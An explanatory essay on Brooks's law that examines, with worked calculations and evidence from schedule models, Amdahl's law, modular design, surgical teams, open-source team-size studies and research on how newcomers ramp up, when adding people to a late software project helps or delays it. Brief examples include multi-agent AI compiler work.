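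Adding people may get more done but still not enough to finish on time. The original three would have needed until month 17.3, so the project contains 52 person-months of work. Two recruits would have to join by the end of month 1 for the team to finish by month 12. If repartitioning required no work, they could join as late as the middle of month 3.

A manager who waits longer can try to compensate by hiring more people, but this works only up to a point. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, studied 63 software projects, mostly in aerospace. As Brooks reports, Boehm found that the cheapest schedule for a project of *M* person-months is about 2.5 × *M*^(1/3) months, and that hardly any projects finished in less than three quarters of that time, however many people worked on them.

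The table below applies both calculations to McConnell's example. It assumes that one veteran can train any number of recruits in a month and that repartitioning always takes 3 person-months, which favors large, late additions. The last column is only a rough guide, because it applies Boehm's limit to the remaining work and he derived that limit from whole projects.

| Recruits join at end of month | Person-months left | Months to deadline | Recruits needed | Shortest likely time, in months |
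|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 11 | 2 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 34 | 6 | 4 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 25 | 3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 22 | 2 | 20 | 5.3 |

The manager would need to add people by around month 6 to have a realistic chance of meeting the deadline. People added between then and month 9 probably wouldn't enable the team to finish the whole system on time, but they could still increase the amount of work done by the deadline. That would help if the team can deliver a useful part of the system.

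At the end of month 6, the team has done 18 of the 52 person-months of work, or 35 percent, but its plan puts it at 50 percent. At the end of month 9, the developers still think they are 75 percent done, but they have done only 52 percent. They don't admit that they will be late until month 11. Poor tracking works in favour of late additions when the date can slip, but against them when it can't, because the team discovers that it needs more people when it is already too late for them to save the schedule.

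A manager with a fixed deadline therefore has to recruit before progress reports show that more people are needed. One way is to plan the team's growth in advance. According to McConnell, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory recommends starting with a small senior team and adding people once that team has mostly settled the initial requirements and the system's overall structure.

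## Tasks that can be done independently

Even with plenty of time left, new people can't speed up the work if they have nothing to start on or must constantly ask the others questions. Independent tasks avoid both problems, because no task has to wait for another to finish and no worker has to consult another along the way.

Being able to start a task without waiting for someone else is different from being able to do it without talking to them. A plasterer doesn't need to talk to the bricklayer, but can't begin until the wall is standing. Two lawyers can start drafting the two halves of a contract at the same time, but whenever one changes a definition, the other may have to rewrite a clause, so they need to keep talking.

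If tasks have to wait for earlier ones, newcomers stand idle, and their monthly output, *e* in the break-even inequality, can fall to zero. If workers have to consult each other, each person gets less done and every newcomer also takes time from the veterans, so *e* can become negative. Brooks makes a similar distinction at the end of his chapter, writing that sequential constraints determine how many months a project needs, while the number of independent subtasks determines how many people it can use.

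### How much work is ready to start

The amount of waiting in a project changes as the work goes on. Madachy's *Software Process Concurrence* represents this with a curve. "Process concurrence" is the degree to which finishing some work makes other work available, an idea Madachy adapted from Ford and Sterman's research on product development.

To draw the curve, a planner divides the project into small tasks of equal size, such as 60 lines of code each. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of tasks the team has finished, and the vertical axis shows the percentage that are either finished or ready to start. If 30 percent of the tasks are finished and another 25 percent could start now, the curve is at 55 percent. It can never fall below the diagonal, because the vertical axis includes the finished tasks. Its height above the diagonal is the percentage of tasks that are ready to start.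 If that height is 5 percent in a project of 200 tasks, ten tasks are ready, and an eleventh person has nothing to do unless two people can share a task.

A ten-storey building is the simplest case. At the start, only the first floor, 10 percent of the work, is ready to be built. When the builders finish it, they can start the second, and so on to the top. Exactly one floor is ready at any time, so the curve runs parallel to the diagonal, and the limit on how many builders can work at once never changes.

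Complex new software has a different curve. Someone first has to design the architecture that the rest of the program depends on, including its shared data and the interfaces between its parts. Madachy suggests this might be 20 percent of the work. Once it is finished, people can start on many other parts at the same time, and the curve rises well above the diagonal. It approaches the diagonal again near the end, when the team has to fit the parts together, so extra people are most useful in the middle.

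Translating an existing program from one language to another can be done almost entirely in parallel, because each person can convert a different portion of the old code. All of the work can start on the first day except the last few percent, which is integrating the translated pieces.

One phase of a project can also hold up the next. Madachy's example is a website where a large organisation's employees can look up and change their personnel records. Analysts define what the system must do, and designers can start only on the parts the analysts have defined.

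| Definition finished | Design ready to start or already done |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11% |
| 55% | 26% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% |

When the analysts are more than halfway through, the designers can have started only about a quarter of their work. If the design is late at that point, any added designers will probably be idle. Another analyst might help if two analysts can share the definition. An existing architecture for personnel systems would also help. Madachy calculates that with one, about 50 percent more of the design would be available when the analysts have finished 60 percent of the definition.

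These curves are illustrations rather than measurements, and Madachy acknowledges that researchers need more data from real projects. They also account only for tasks that must wait for other tasks, so two tasks can count as ready to start even if the people doing them would have to talk constantly. But the curves help to explain why, in the simulations by Hsia and colleagues, adding people delayed the finish only when sequential constraints reached a certain level.

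### The ceiling on speed-up

Amdahl's law quantifies how much waiting limits a team. It is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who doubted that linking many processors could make computers much faster. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of executed instructions went on managing data, which seemed to require working in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but were highly unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that this work alone would limit the speedup from extra processors to a factor of five to seven.

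His paper contains no equation, but the law now has a standard form. Suppose one worker would finish a job in one unit of time. A share *s* of the job is serial, so that only one worker can do it at a time, and *n* workers divide the rest equally. The job then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*, and the team is faster than one worker by a factor of

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

However large the team grows, the speedup never exceeds 1/*s*, where *s* is the fraction of the job that is serial. If a quarter of the job is serial, the limit is four times the speed of one worker. Four workers are 2.3 times as fast as one, eight are 2.9 times, and a hundred are 3.9 times.

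The formula omits the time spent on coordination, so a real team will usually do worse. Gunther (2007), in *Modeling the Mythical Man-Month*, added the time that pairs of workers spend talking to each other, which gives the job a best team size, as in the last of Brooks's four curves. In his illustration, conversations take up roughly fifteen minutes of every hour, and the best team has only two or three programmers. The table below assumes much less coordination, with each pair of workers spending 1 percent of the job's original effort on it and the team sharing this extra work equally. It also assumes that a quarter of the job is serial.

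| Workers | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up with coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the team is at full size from the start, so it doesn't account for when the serial work comes, which matters a great deal when people are added late. Ignoring training and coordination, if a job takes 12 person-months and 3 of them are serial, four people would need 5.25 months, with 3 for the serial part and 2.25 for the rest. Eight people would need about 4.1 months.

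Suppose the serial part is the architecture, which comes first. If four more people join at the end of month 3, 9 person-months of work that everyone can share remain, and the job finishes at about month 4.1, just as it would if they had joined at the start. But if the serial part is a final test, the original four finish everything else by month 2.25, and anyone who joins after that saves no time, even though 3 of the 5.25 months remain. A manager considering a late addition therefore needs to know the serial share of the remaining work, which may be very different from that of the whole project.

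The law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but extra people can sometimes do more work in the same time. If preparing an experiment takes a month and each person can then run trials for three months, four people complete four times as many trials as one person by the end of month 4. This is useful when the deadline is fixed and more trials would give a better answer.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of AI models. It timed teams of different sizes, giving each model its tasks in advance to keep coordination simple. The law set a clear limit on the gains, and teams with highly serial tasks gained almost nothing. Real work is often only partly shareable, since a task may have room for two workers but not for ten. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) adapts the law to such cases by setting a separate limit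 on how many can work on each subtask at once. It builds on earlier research that used the law to predict when people working together would be idle.

### The shortest schedule that projects achieve

Boehm's 63 projects suggest that in practice, too, a schedule can't be cut below about three quarters of the optimum, or cheapest, schedule. The optimum depends on the kind of project as well as its size. By the equations in Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics*, a project of 100 person-months should take about 14 months if the work is familiar and loosely constrained, and about 11 if hardware and outside requirements constrain it tightly.

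Bertrand Meyer, the computer scientist whose post in Communications of the ACM described McConnell's article as a definitive refutation, thinks this floor should replace Brooks's law. *A theorem of software engineering*, another version of that post, relies on a survey of studies and cost models in McConnell's 2006 book on estimation. By Meyer's account, the studies and models all show that spending more can shorten a project by at most 25 percent. He stresses that a gain of up to a quarter is real and that competent managers should use it. In his view, Brooks's law merely describes what happens when bad managers keep adding people to meet deadlines.

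This speedup takes much more total effort, though. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a later version of Boehm's cost model in which shortening the schedule by a quarter takes 43 percent more effort. Doing 43 percent more work in 75 percent of the time requires 1.9 times as many people. The true increase in effort may be higher. When they calculated how much extra effort would make the model match its data on severely shortened projects, the median was 94 percent in one set of projects and 62 percent in a more recent one.

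Their data also make the minimum schedule look less firm than Meyer suggests. Of the 99 projects in one database that reported a normal schedule, 19 finished in less than 77 percent of the time the model calculated. Some of these teams may have worked unusually fast, and the model may have overestimated how long others needed. Either way, a manager can't treat three quarters of a calculated schedule as a precise physical limit.

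A more serious objection to Meyer is that these data, like Brooks's curves, concern planned staffing rather than late additions. Meyer acknowledges that Brooks was writing about projects that are already late but offers no separate evidence about them, so Boehm's floor and Brooks's law could both be true.

People who join midway can hardly finish a project sooner than if they had been there from the first day, so the floor still applies to late additions. But it limits the total length of the project, not how much time an addition can save. By the formula that Brooks quotes, the optimum schedule for 100 person-months is about 11.6 months, and the floor is about 8.7. A team of four would need 25 months, and with help early enough it could save far more than a quarter of that time without coming near the floor.

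QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, has published more pessimistic figures from its own database. QSM's *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression* compares teams of about five people or fewer with teams of twenty or more. For a typical information system of 100,000 lines of code, a team of 32 finished only about a week sooner than a team of four. The larger team used 178 person-months instead of 24.5 and created more than five times as many defects. QSM thinks repairing these defects used up most of the time the extra people should have saved.

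Kate Armel and Donald Beckett of QSM studied large business software projects. In *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*, published in Project Times, they report that heavily staffed projects of up to 100,000 lines of code took no more time than average, and sometimes less. Above that size, the advantage disappeared. The heavily staffed projects cost about three times the average at 50,000 lines and almost eight times at a million.

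QSM has a commercial interest in these conclusions. Its estimation model, SLIM, already assumes that lengthening a schedule by 19 percent halves the cost, a trade-off Boehm called the most controversial aspect of the model. The comparisons also don't show why some teams were large. If managers assigned more people to projects that were unusually hard or already in trouble, the difficulty of the work could explain many of the defects and much of the cost. Like Boehm's data, the figures compare teams of different sizes without separating out people who joined late. Armel and Beckett themselves write that it is hard to tell whether adding staff to a late project makes it later.

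### Debugging, integration and search

Debugging was Brooks's main example of sequential work in software. He also observed that the last faults take longer to find than the first, so the work may become harder to share as a project nears its end. But people can share debugging more easily when they can see more separate failures at once.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had a group of AI agents write a compiler. AI agents are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. According to Anthropic, dividing up the debugging was trivial while many different tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they were all working on one giant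 task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes.

Carlini made the work divisible again with GCC, an established compiler. Each agent compiled part of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler (InfoQ, 2026). A failure then probably came from those remaining files, and different agents could look for different bugs. Human programmers could use the same method only if they had a trusted version to compare with. The method could also miss faults that appear only when the new compiler handles two particular files together.

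Integration testing, which checks that the finished parts work together, is harder to share. It can't be completed until every part exists. A larger team can divide up the test cases, but a failure may come from any combination of parts, so finding the cause often takes several people who know different parts. Charles Portman of International Computers Limited told Brooks that a team still has four months of work left when everything has been seen to work together.

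Teams can reduce this problem by integrating early and often. Brooks describes a group at Microsoft that built and tested its whole system every night. This left less integration for the end, when newcomers would have been least able to help. But whenever the nightly build failed, the group stopped the whole process until someone found and fixed the fault. If people added late cause more of these failures, everyone loses time, including those whose tasks are independent.

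Searching is often easy to share, especially when each find is useful no matter who makes it. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to run 50 agents at a time looking for errors in a compiler. They found one every four minutes in the part that produces code for AMD graphics chips, and almost two a minute in the part for ordinary PC processors.

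A search that ends at the first success can also pass both tests, if people look in different places. Suppose one of 100 files contains a fault, all are equally likely to be the faulty one, and checking a file takes a day. One person needs 50.5 days on average to find the fault. Ten people who divide the files equally need 5.5 days on average, but if all ten check the files in the same order, they still need 50.5. When they divide the files, they need to consult each other only to agree on the division at the start and to announce the result.

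Even when nobody can shorten an individual attempt, adding people can raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt takes six weeks and has a one-in-five chance of success. After six weeks, one person has a 20 percent chance of an answer, five people have a 67 percent chance, and ten have an 89 percent chance. These figures assume the attempts are independent. If everyone relies on the same mistaken idea, ten attempts are no better than one. Anyone who joins less than six weeks before the deadline cannot complete an attempt in time.

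## Modular work and the evidence from open-source teams

Few technical projects divide into tasks as separate as checking a hundred files for one fault. The parts of a large program depend on one another's data and results, so the people who write them need some coordination. If the work is modular, they only have to agree on the interfaces, which are the rules for how one part may use another, and don't need to learn how the other parts work inside.

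### Information hiding

Brooks ran OS/360 on the opposite principle, that every programmer should see all the material about the system, so each one had a copy of the project workbook. After about six months, a copy was five feet thick and updates came to about 150 pages a day. The workbook eventually exceeded 10,000 pages.

David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, thought programmers would work best if they were shown the details of only their own part of a system. In his method, called information hiding, a module is a piece of software with its own data and operations, and other parts of the system can reach the data only through those operations. For example, other modules can use a calendar module to check whether someone is free at three o'clock, but they have no access to the way it stores appointments. Its programmer can therefore change the storage without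 telling anyone, as long as the results stay the same.

In 1975, Brooks called reliance on this method "a recipe for disaster". He agreed that complete and precise interfaces were good design, but he doubted that a team would ever get them perfect. If one programmer takes "three o'clock" to mean local time and another London time, both modules can pass their own tests and still fail together. One of the programmers may notice the mistake if they can read each other's code. Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, also favoured openness, because colleagues spot each other's errors and people take more care over work that others will see.

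Twenty years later, Brooks wrote that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". He now thought information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design. It makes a system easier to change, and it lets programmers assemble large, tested parts instead of writing everything statement by statement. He still held that either method could end in disaster because, as he had warned in 1975, programmers who don't know exactly what another module does will introduce bugs.

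Brooks's reversal was about design, not staffing, but information hiding also reduces the time that people added late spend learning the system. Suppose a system has ten modules, and it takes a week to learn the inside of a module and half a day to learn its interface. A newcomer who has to understand everything needs ten weeks. One who works on a single module has to learn its inside and the other nine interfaces, which takes just under two weeks.

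Modular work also needs less coordination. Thirty people who all have to coordinate with each other form 435 pairs. If they split into six teams of five, and each team deals with the others through one representative, there are 75 pairs, 60 within teams and 15 between representatives.

Modules still depend on each other, unlike independent tasks such as searching different files. Two people whose modules use each other must talk whenever the interface turns out to be wrong or incomplete, and one may have to wait for the other's module before testing their own. Mills reduced this waiting by first building a skeleton of the whole system, with an empty placeholder for every part, and then filling in the parts one at a time. A newcomer can run a new module in such a system while the modules it connects to are still placeholders, but a full test has to wait for the real ones.

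Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, compared nine large systems and found that programmers produced less on those with more interaction among programmers and among parts of the system. They produced about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions, 5,000 on those with some, and 1,500 on those with many. But the systems with many interactions may simply have been harder to write. Brooks raised a similar doubt about figures from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the programs with the largest teams had the lowest output per person. He couldn't tell whether those programs had more people because they were more complicated, or took longer because they had more people.

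### Modules must exist before people join

Modularity helps with a late addition only if the team already has it. Drawing new boundaries through half-finished work is itself repartitioning.

Adding people doesn't necessarily speed up the writing of specifications, which describe how a system behaves as seen from outside. Early in the OS/360 project, Brooks had to decide who would write them. Ten architects said they could do it properly in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his group could do it on time and would otherwise sit idle for ten months. Brooks chose the programmers, but they finished three months late anyway, and their specifications were much worse. He estimated that the system's resulting lack of unity added a year to debugging.

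The manager of a late and tangled system may be tempted to do the same, because the newcomers need something to do. Having a few veterans settle the interfaces first would probably be better. But each week the veterans spend on this leaves the newcomers one week less to make up for the time the team loses by adding them.

Good boundaries between components take extra work even when a team plans them from the start. By Brooks's rule of thumb, a component of a larger system costs at least three times as much as a stand-alone program that does the same thing. The component has to conform to precise interfaces and stay within its share of memory, and the team has to test it with the other parts. The team must do most of this work before it knows whether it will be late.

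Many systems are modular in some places and tangled in others. A manager can assign newcomers to the parts with clean interfaces and leave the rest to the veterans. This won't help much if the tangled parts are causing the delay, unless it frees veterans to work on them.

### Dividing work by role

Mills also proposed a way to use more people without dividing up the program. Brooks described it in *The Mythical Man-Month* as a surgical team. One chief programmer, the surgeon, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code, discusses the design with the surgeon and can take over if necessary. The other eight people support them:

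- an administrator, who handles money, staff, space and machines
- an editor, who improves the documentation
- two secretaries, one for the administrator and one for the editor
- a clerk, who keeps the technical records
- a toolsmith, who builds and maintains the team's tools
- a tester, who devises test cases
- a "language lawyer", who finds efficient ways to use the programming language

Ten people work on the program, but only one or two design it. In an ordinary team of ten, everyone might have to coordinate with everyone else, which makes 45 pairs. If the other nine deal mainly with the surgeon, the chief programmer, little more than nine pairs need to coordinate.

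Several of these roles suit people who join late. A tester can write test cases from the specification without knowing how the program works inside. A language lawyer may need only two or three days to study a question and can serve two or three surgeons. A new copilot, by contrast, would have to learn all the code.

How much support staff speed up the work depends on how much of the programmers' time they free. Charles Portman, a manager at International Computers Limited, found that his teams took about twice as long over each job as they had estimated. He asked them to keep daily logs, which showed that they spent only half of their working week on programming and debugging. The rest went on things like meetings, paperwork, short unrelated jobs, illness and waiting for broken machines. If support staff had freed a tenth of the week, the programmers would have had a fifth more time for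 programming, without having to teach anyone the code.

This approach soon reaches a limit because one surgeon can use only so much help. A large system needs several surgical teams, and their surgeons have to divide the program into parts and agree on interfaces. Support roles can therefore make a modular project more efficient, but they don't remove the need for modules.

### Output per person and total output

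The largest body of data on team size comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Websites such as GitHub store the code and record who made each commit (a saved set of changes) and when, so researchers can compare the output of teams of different sizes.

Many of these researchers study output per person and treat a decline as evidence for Brooks's law. But a team can produce less per person and more in total. If output per person is proportional to *n*^(−*k*), where *n* is the number of people, total output is proportional to

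*n* × *n*^(−*k*) = *n*^(1−*k*)

Total output shrinks as the team grows only if *k* is greater than 1, which means output per person falls faster than 1/*n*. If *k* is 0.3, doubling the team cuts each person's output by 19 percent, which makes the work more expensive, but still multiplies total monthly output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

### Two opposite results

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that larger groups produced more per person. They studied 164 open-source projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors, comparing the number of commits in each five-day window with the number of developers active in it. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. The effect was mostly confined to projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers in total.

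They suggest two mechanisms. A commit may prompt others, for example when a developer notices a bug in a colleague's change and fixes it. Also, a few people make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of these people.

Neither mechanism implies that an ordinary recruit would speed up a late project. If commits prompt repairs, a newcomer's mistakes increase the commit count. If the gain comes from exceptional contributors, it depends on whom the manager adds. Commits could also grow faster than the number of developers even if nobody helped anyone else, because more developers may become active as a release approaches and each may work harder. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that the successful projects they studied came from a much larger population.

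Scholtes and colleagues (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, reached the opposite conclusion. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that individuals contribute less as their group grows. The study covered about 580,000 commits in 58 of the 100 most copied projects on GitHub. All 58 had more than 50 active developers. Anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days counted as a team member, because developers inactive for that long had only about a 10 percent chance of contributing again.

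Maillart and Sornette (2019), in their reply *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, summarise results in which weekly commits per team member fell as team size to the power −0.75, and the amount of text changed per member fell as team size to the power −0.86. Despite these steep declines, doubling a team would increase total commits by 19 percent and total changed text by 10 percent.

Part of the decline comes from counting occasional contributors as members. Among developers active in a given week, output per person fell only as team size to the power −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for changed text. The two sets of figures suggest that the number of people active in a week grew roughly as the square root of team size, so a project with four times as many members would have only about twice as many people active in a typical week. Full-time recruits on a paid project wouldn't lower the average in this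 way.

The study also links the decline to coordination. In the projects where output per person fell most steeply, each developer had to build on changes by more colleagues as the team grew. One would expect this if those projects lacked good modules, though the study didn't measure modularity directly.

Maillart and Sornette argue that the two results may not conflict, because Scholtes and colleagues studied only large projects, in which the gains that Sornette and colleagues found are weak or absent. They also object to averaging when a few people do most of the work, because one very active contributor can change the average a lot.

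### Choice of projects and choice of method

If project size explains the disagreement, small teams should benefit from growing. Muric and colleagues (2019) found that they do in *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity*, a study of more than 2 million GitHub and Wikipedia users. In small groups, output grew faster than the number of people, but the gain levelled off in larger groups. For GitHub teams, it began to weaken beyond about ten members.

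Muric and colleagues also calculated an effective team size, which is lower when a few members do most of the work. Ten people who contribute equally have an effective size of ten, but if one person does 55 percent of the work and the other nine do 5 percent each, it is about 5.3. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, point out that such teams resemble the surgical teams Brooks described, with a few people doing most of the work and others contributing occasionally. These results don't show that a late project would gain from ten more full-time programmers who each need an equal share of the work.

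Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights*, sampled GitHub projects from ten ranges of team size, from 2 to 1,711 members, to avoid favouring either small or large teams. A random sample would have contained very few large teams, because most collaborative projects on GitHub have only a handful of developers. Their sample covered 201 projects, over 100,000 developers and more than 3 million commits. They measured output in eight ways over 42-week periods.

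Output per person fell as teams grew on all eight measures, in proportion to team size raised to a power between −0.20 and −0.34. Doubling a team would therefore still multiply its total output by about 1.6 to 1.7. Output per person was highest in teams of 7 or 19 on two of the measures, and for people working alone on the other six.

Gote and colleagues conclude that collaboration structure can explain the decline, but their results don't support this. They repeated the analysis while holding constant the number of colleagues whose code each developer edited and the share of edits that developers made to other people's code. The decline became steeper, with exponents between −0.36 and −0.52. If these aspects of collaboration were causing the decline, it should have become shallower. The two measures do help explain why teams of similar size differ so much in output per person. Team size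 alone accounted for at most 11 percent of the variation, and adding the two measures raised this to between 33 and 49 percent.

The second of these measures offers some support for modular work. Output per person was lower in teams whose members more often edited other people's code. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) reports a similar pattern for individual developers. Gote and colleagues suggest that projects could benefit from dividing their code into modules and giving each to a different sub-team.

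However, they also found higher output in teams whose members edited the code of more colleagues, which seems to suggest the opposite. This link may be partly automatic, because someone who makes more changes is likely to edit more people's code. Neither result shows what would happen if a team reorganised its code into modules.

To test whether the choice of projects explained the original dispute, Gut and Goldman applied each group's method to the other group's projects. With the method of Scholtes and colleagues, output per person fell in 130 of 159 projects from the Sornette study. With the method of Sornette and colleagues, it rose in 55 of the 58 projects from the Scholtes study. The results therefore depended more on the method than on the choice of projects.

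They found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had apparently discarded periods in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removed many of the weaker effects. In the Scholtes study, the first days of a project could distort the trend. Developers often write code privately and upload it all at once while the project has few members, which makes small teams look extremely productive.

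Correcting these biases narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Across both sets of projects, output per person rose in about 85 percent of cases under the corrected Sornette method and about 37 percent under the corrected Scholtes method. One remaining difference is the period over which each method counts active people. The Sornette method uses five days, so it shows how output varies between busy and quiet weeks. The Scholtes method uses most of a year, so it comes closer to showing what happens as a project's membership grows.

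### Four tools, one sign and different slopes

These studies also depend on software that extracts the data from project records. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) used four such tools to repeat Gote and colleagues' central analysis: Codeface, git2net, GrimoireLab and Kaiaulu. Part of the original code was missing, so they rebuilt it with help from one of the original researchers. Limited computing power restricted them to ten projects.

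With all four tools, output per person fell as teams grew. This held for commits, for changes in the number of functions (named blocks of code) and for Halstead effort, which uses the symbols and names in code to estimate how hard it is to write. The size of the decline varied widely between measures, as the table shows. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents.

| Measure of output | Exponent per person, original data | Exponent per person, four tools | Total output after doubling, original data | Total output after doubling, four tools |
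|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | −0.45 | −0.46 to −0.54 | × 1.46 | × 1.38 to 1.45 |
| Functions | −0.52 | −0.90 to −0.95 | × 1.39 | × 1.04 to 1.07 |
| Halstead effort | −0.35 | −1.03 to −1.21 | × 1.57 | × 0.86 to 0.98 |

Hoess and colleagues counted a tool as supporting Brooks's law if all its estimates of the link between team size and output per person were negative. By that standard, all four tools do. But only the last measure shows total output falling, and two of its four estimates are too close to −1 to be sure.

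The steep figures also seem to come from how Hoess and colleagues processed the data. Gote and colleagues' original data for the same ten projects gave an exponent of only −0.35 for Halstead effort, whereas the new analysis gave −1.08 with the same tool, git2net. The replication therefore strengthens the case that output per person falls, but how fast it falls remains uncertain.

The results for collaboration varied more between tools. In the data from three tools, output per person rose with the number of colleagues a developer was linked to, but it fell in the data from GrimoireLab. GrimoireLab doesn't record who edited whose code, so Hoess and colleagues used a cruder count of links. The findings about collaboration structure are therefore less certain than the finding about team size.

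### From larger teams to late additions

None of these studies isolates people who joined a project because it was late. A 42-week period includes both a newcomer's first weeks, when veterans lose the most time to teaching, and months of ordinary work. An enlarged team may produce more over the whole period and still miss a deadline near the beginning.

How quickly output per person falls still matters, because it affects how long newcomers take to make up for the work lost in adding them. Suppose a team doubles in size, and training and repartitioning together take as much work as the original team does in a month. If doubling multiplies monthly output by 1.6, the newcomers make up for the lost work about 1.7 months after their training ends. If it multiplies output by only 1.19, as the commit figures from the Scholtes study imply, they need more than five months. Total output rises in both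 cases, but in the second, doubling the team would delay any project with less than five months left after training.

Open-source contributors choose their projects. A project that is going well may attract more people, so high output can be a cause of a large team as well as a result. Many contributors also choose their own tasks, so they can pick ones they already know how to do, but a manager who adds staff to a late project has to assign them to whatever remains unfinished.

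Commits and changed text are also poor measures of progress toward a finished product. A hundred commits might add a feature that users need or repair damage done by earlier commits. *Analyzing the Productivity of GitHub Teams based on Formation Phase Activity* (2020) measures output even more broadly, counting communication as well as code. Among teams of seven or more people, it reports more with high output per person than with low. But Brooks warned about the time that communication takes, and this measure can make a team look more productive when it is spending more time on coordination.

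Studies of industry data can avoid some of these problems by measuring what the finished software does. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Lavazza and colleagues that measured output in function points. The data varied widely in quality, and the study excluded more than half of it. In most cases, Lavazza and colleagues couldn't confidently detect economies or diseconomies of scale. Projects written in Java and Visual Basic showed economies, while those in PL/I, an older IBM language, showed diseconomies.

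## Newcomers who already know the work

Open-source contributors can choose tasks they already understand, and the manager of a late project can get some of the same benefit by choosing recruits who already know the work. Scott Berkun, in *The exceptions to Brooks' Law*, an essay for project managers, argues that the law rests on the false assumption that all added people are equal. His example is a good programmer who already knows the code and is friends with half the team. Adding this person avoids much of the extra teaching and communication that Berkun considers the key reasons for the law.

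Brooks also counted the effort of repartitioning the work, which is still needed in Berkun's example. If the veterans have already divided all the work among themselves, somebody has to divide it again, even for a recruit who knows every line of the code.

### Four kinds of prior knowledge

Berkun's programmer has several advantages at once, but most recruits have only some of them.

General skill includes knowing the programming language, the common tools and how to test software. Veterans don't have to teach these things to a skilled recruit, who also gets more done after training. According to Brooks, team quality matters four times as much in Boehm's cost model as the next most important factor, but that figure describes whole teams rather than late recruits. Farshchi, Yah Jusoh and Azmi Murad (2011), in *Reassessing Brooks' law through consideration of manpower abilities*, simulated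 late additions and found that recruits above a certain capability level could significantly improve a late project's schedule. How far this applies to a real project depends on whether its manager can find such people.

Knowledge of the field means understanding the subject the software deals with, such as payroll or satellite navigation. A newcomer who has it doesn't need the subject explained and is less likely to misread a requirement.

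Knowledge of the project covers its code, its design, the reasons behind past decisions and the team's procedures. Derek Jones points out in the Shape of Code post that newcomers can get this knowledge only from people already working on the project. A recruit who already has it, such as a former member of the team, needs little training. Adding such a person may also reduce repartitioning, if they can take back a part of the system they used to look after.

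Familiarity with the team means knowing who is good at what and how colleagues prefer to work. It makes each conversation shorter, but it doesn't reduce the number of pairs of people who have to talk.

| What the newcomer already has | Training | Repartitioning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Less teaching of tools and methods | No saving | Little saving |
| Knowledge of the field | Less explanation of the subject | No saving | Fewer misunderstandings |
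| Knowledge of the project | Very little teaching | Some saving if a familiar part is free | Fewer questions |
| Familiarity with the team | Less time spent finding the right person to ask | No saving | Shorter conversations |

In Brooks's example, a team of three receives two recruits at the end of month 2, and repartitioning the work adds 3 person-months. If the recruits need a month of training, the five finish at the end of month 5, no sooner than the original three would have. If they need no training, the five have 12 person-months of work left, including the repartitioning, and finish at month 4.4. To shorten the schedule, recruits who need training must join more than three months before the original team would have finished, while those already trained must join more than a month and a half before.

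When coordination is the main burden, familiarity with the team can matter more. In the version of Brooks's example where six recruits join three people and each pair spends a sixth of a person-month on coordination every month, the nine people complete only 3 person-months of work a month. If the recruits know everyone well enough to halve the coordination time in every pair they belong to, the team completes 5.75 person-months a month. If training again stops all other work for month 3, 15 person-months of productive work remain, and the team finishes at about month 5.6 instead of month 8.

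Few people have both kinds of knowledge. Most of those who do are former members of the team or work on neighbouring projects, and moving them may delay their current work. Ben Bryant, a reader of Berkun's essay, objected that so many caveats encourage managers to argue themselves out of any truth. This could happen if a manager counts any experienced programmer as an exception. Berkun's example is much narrower, and a manager can check whether a recruit fits it.

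### How long newcomers take to learn a project

Two years after writing his post, Jones recommended two papers on how newcomers become productive. In one, *Developer Fluency* (2010), Zhou and Mockus counted the tasks developers completed each month. The number levelled off within a few months on three small and medium projects, but took up to twelve months on a large one.

Zhou and Mockus also found that developers' tasks became more important to the project the longer they stayed. When adjusted for task difficulty, productivity did not level off during the three years they measured. A recruit may therefore complete as many tasks as a veteran within months and still be unable to do the most important ones. The recruit can speed up a late project by taking over veterans' routine tasks, but this won't help much if other tasks are causing the delay.

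The other paper, *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, suggests that general skill does little to shorten this period. The study covered eight Microsoft product groups with several thousand developers and measured how long new hires took to match the median output of existing employees. New hires with several years of experience took about as long as those with none to reach the median number of check-ins, or changes submitted to the product's main code. They took about 6 percent longer to reach the median for lines changed and 22 percent longer for files.

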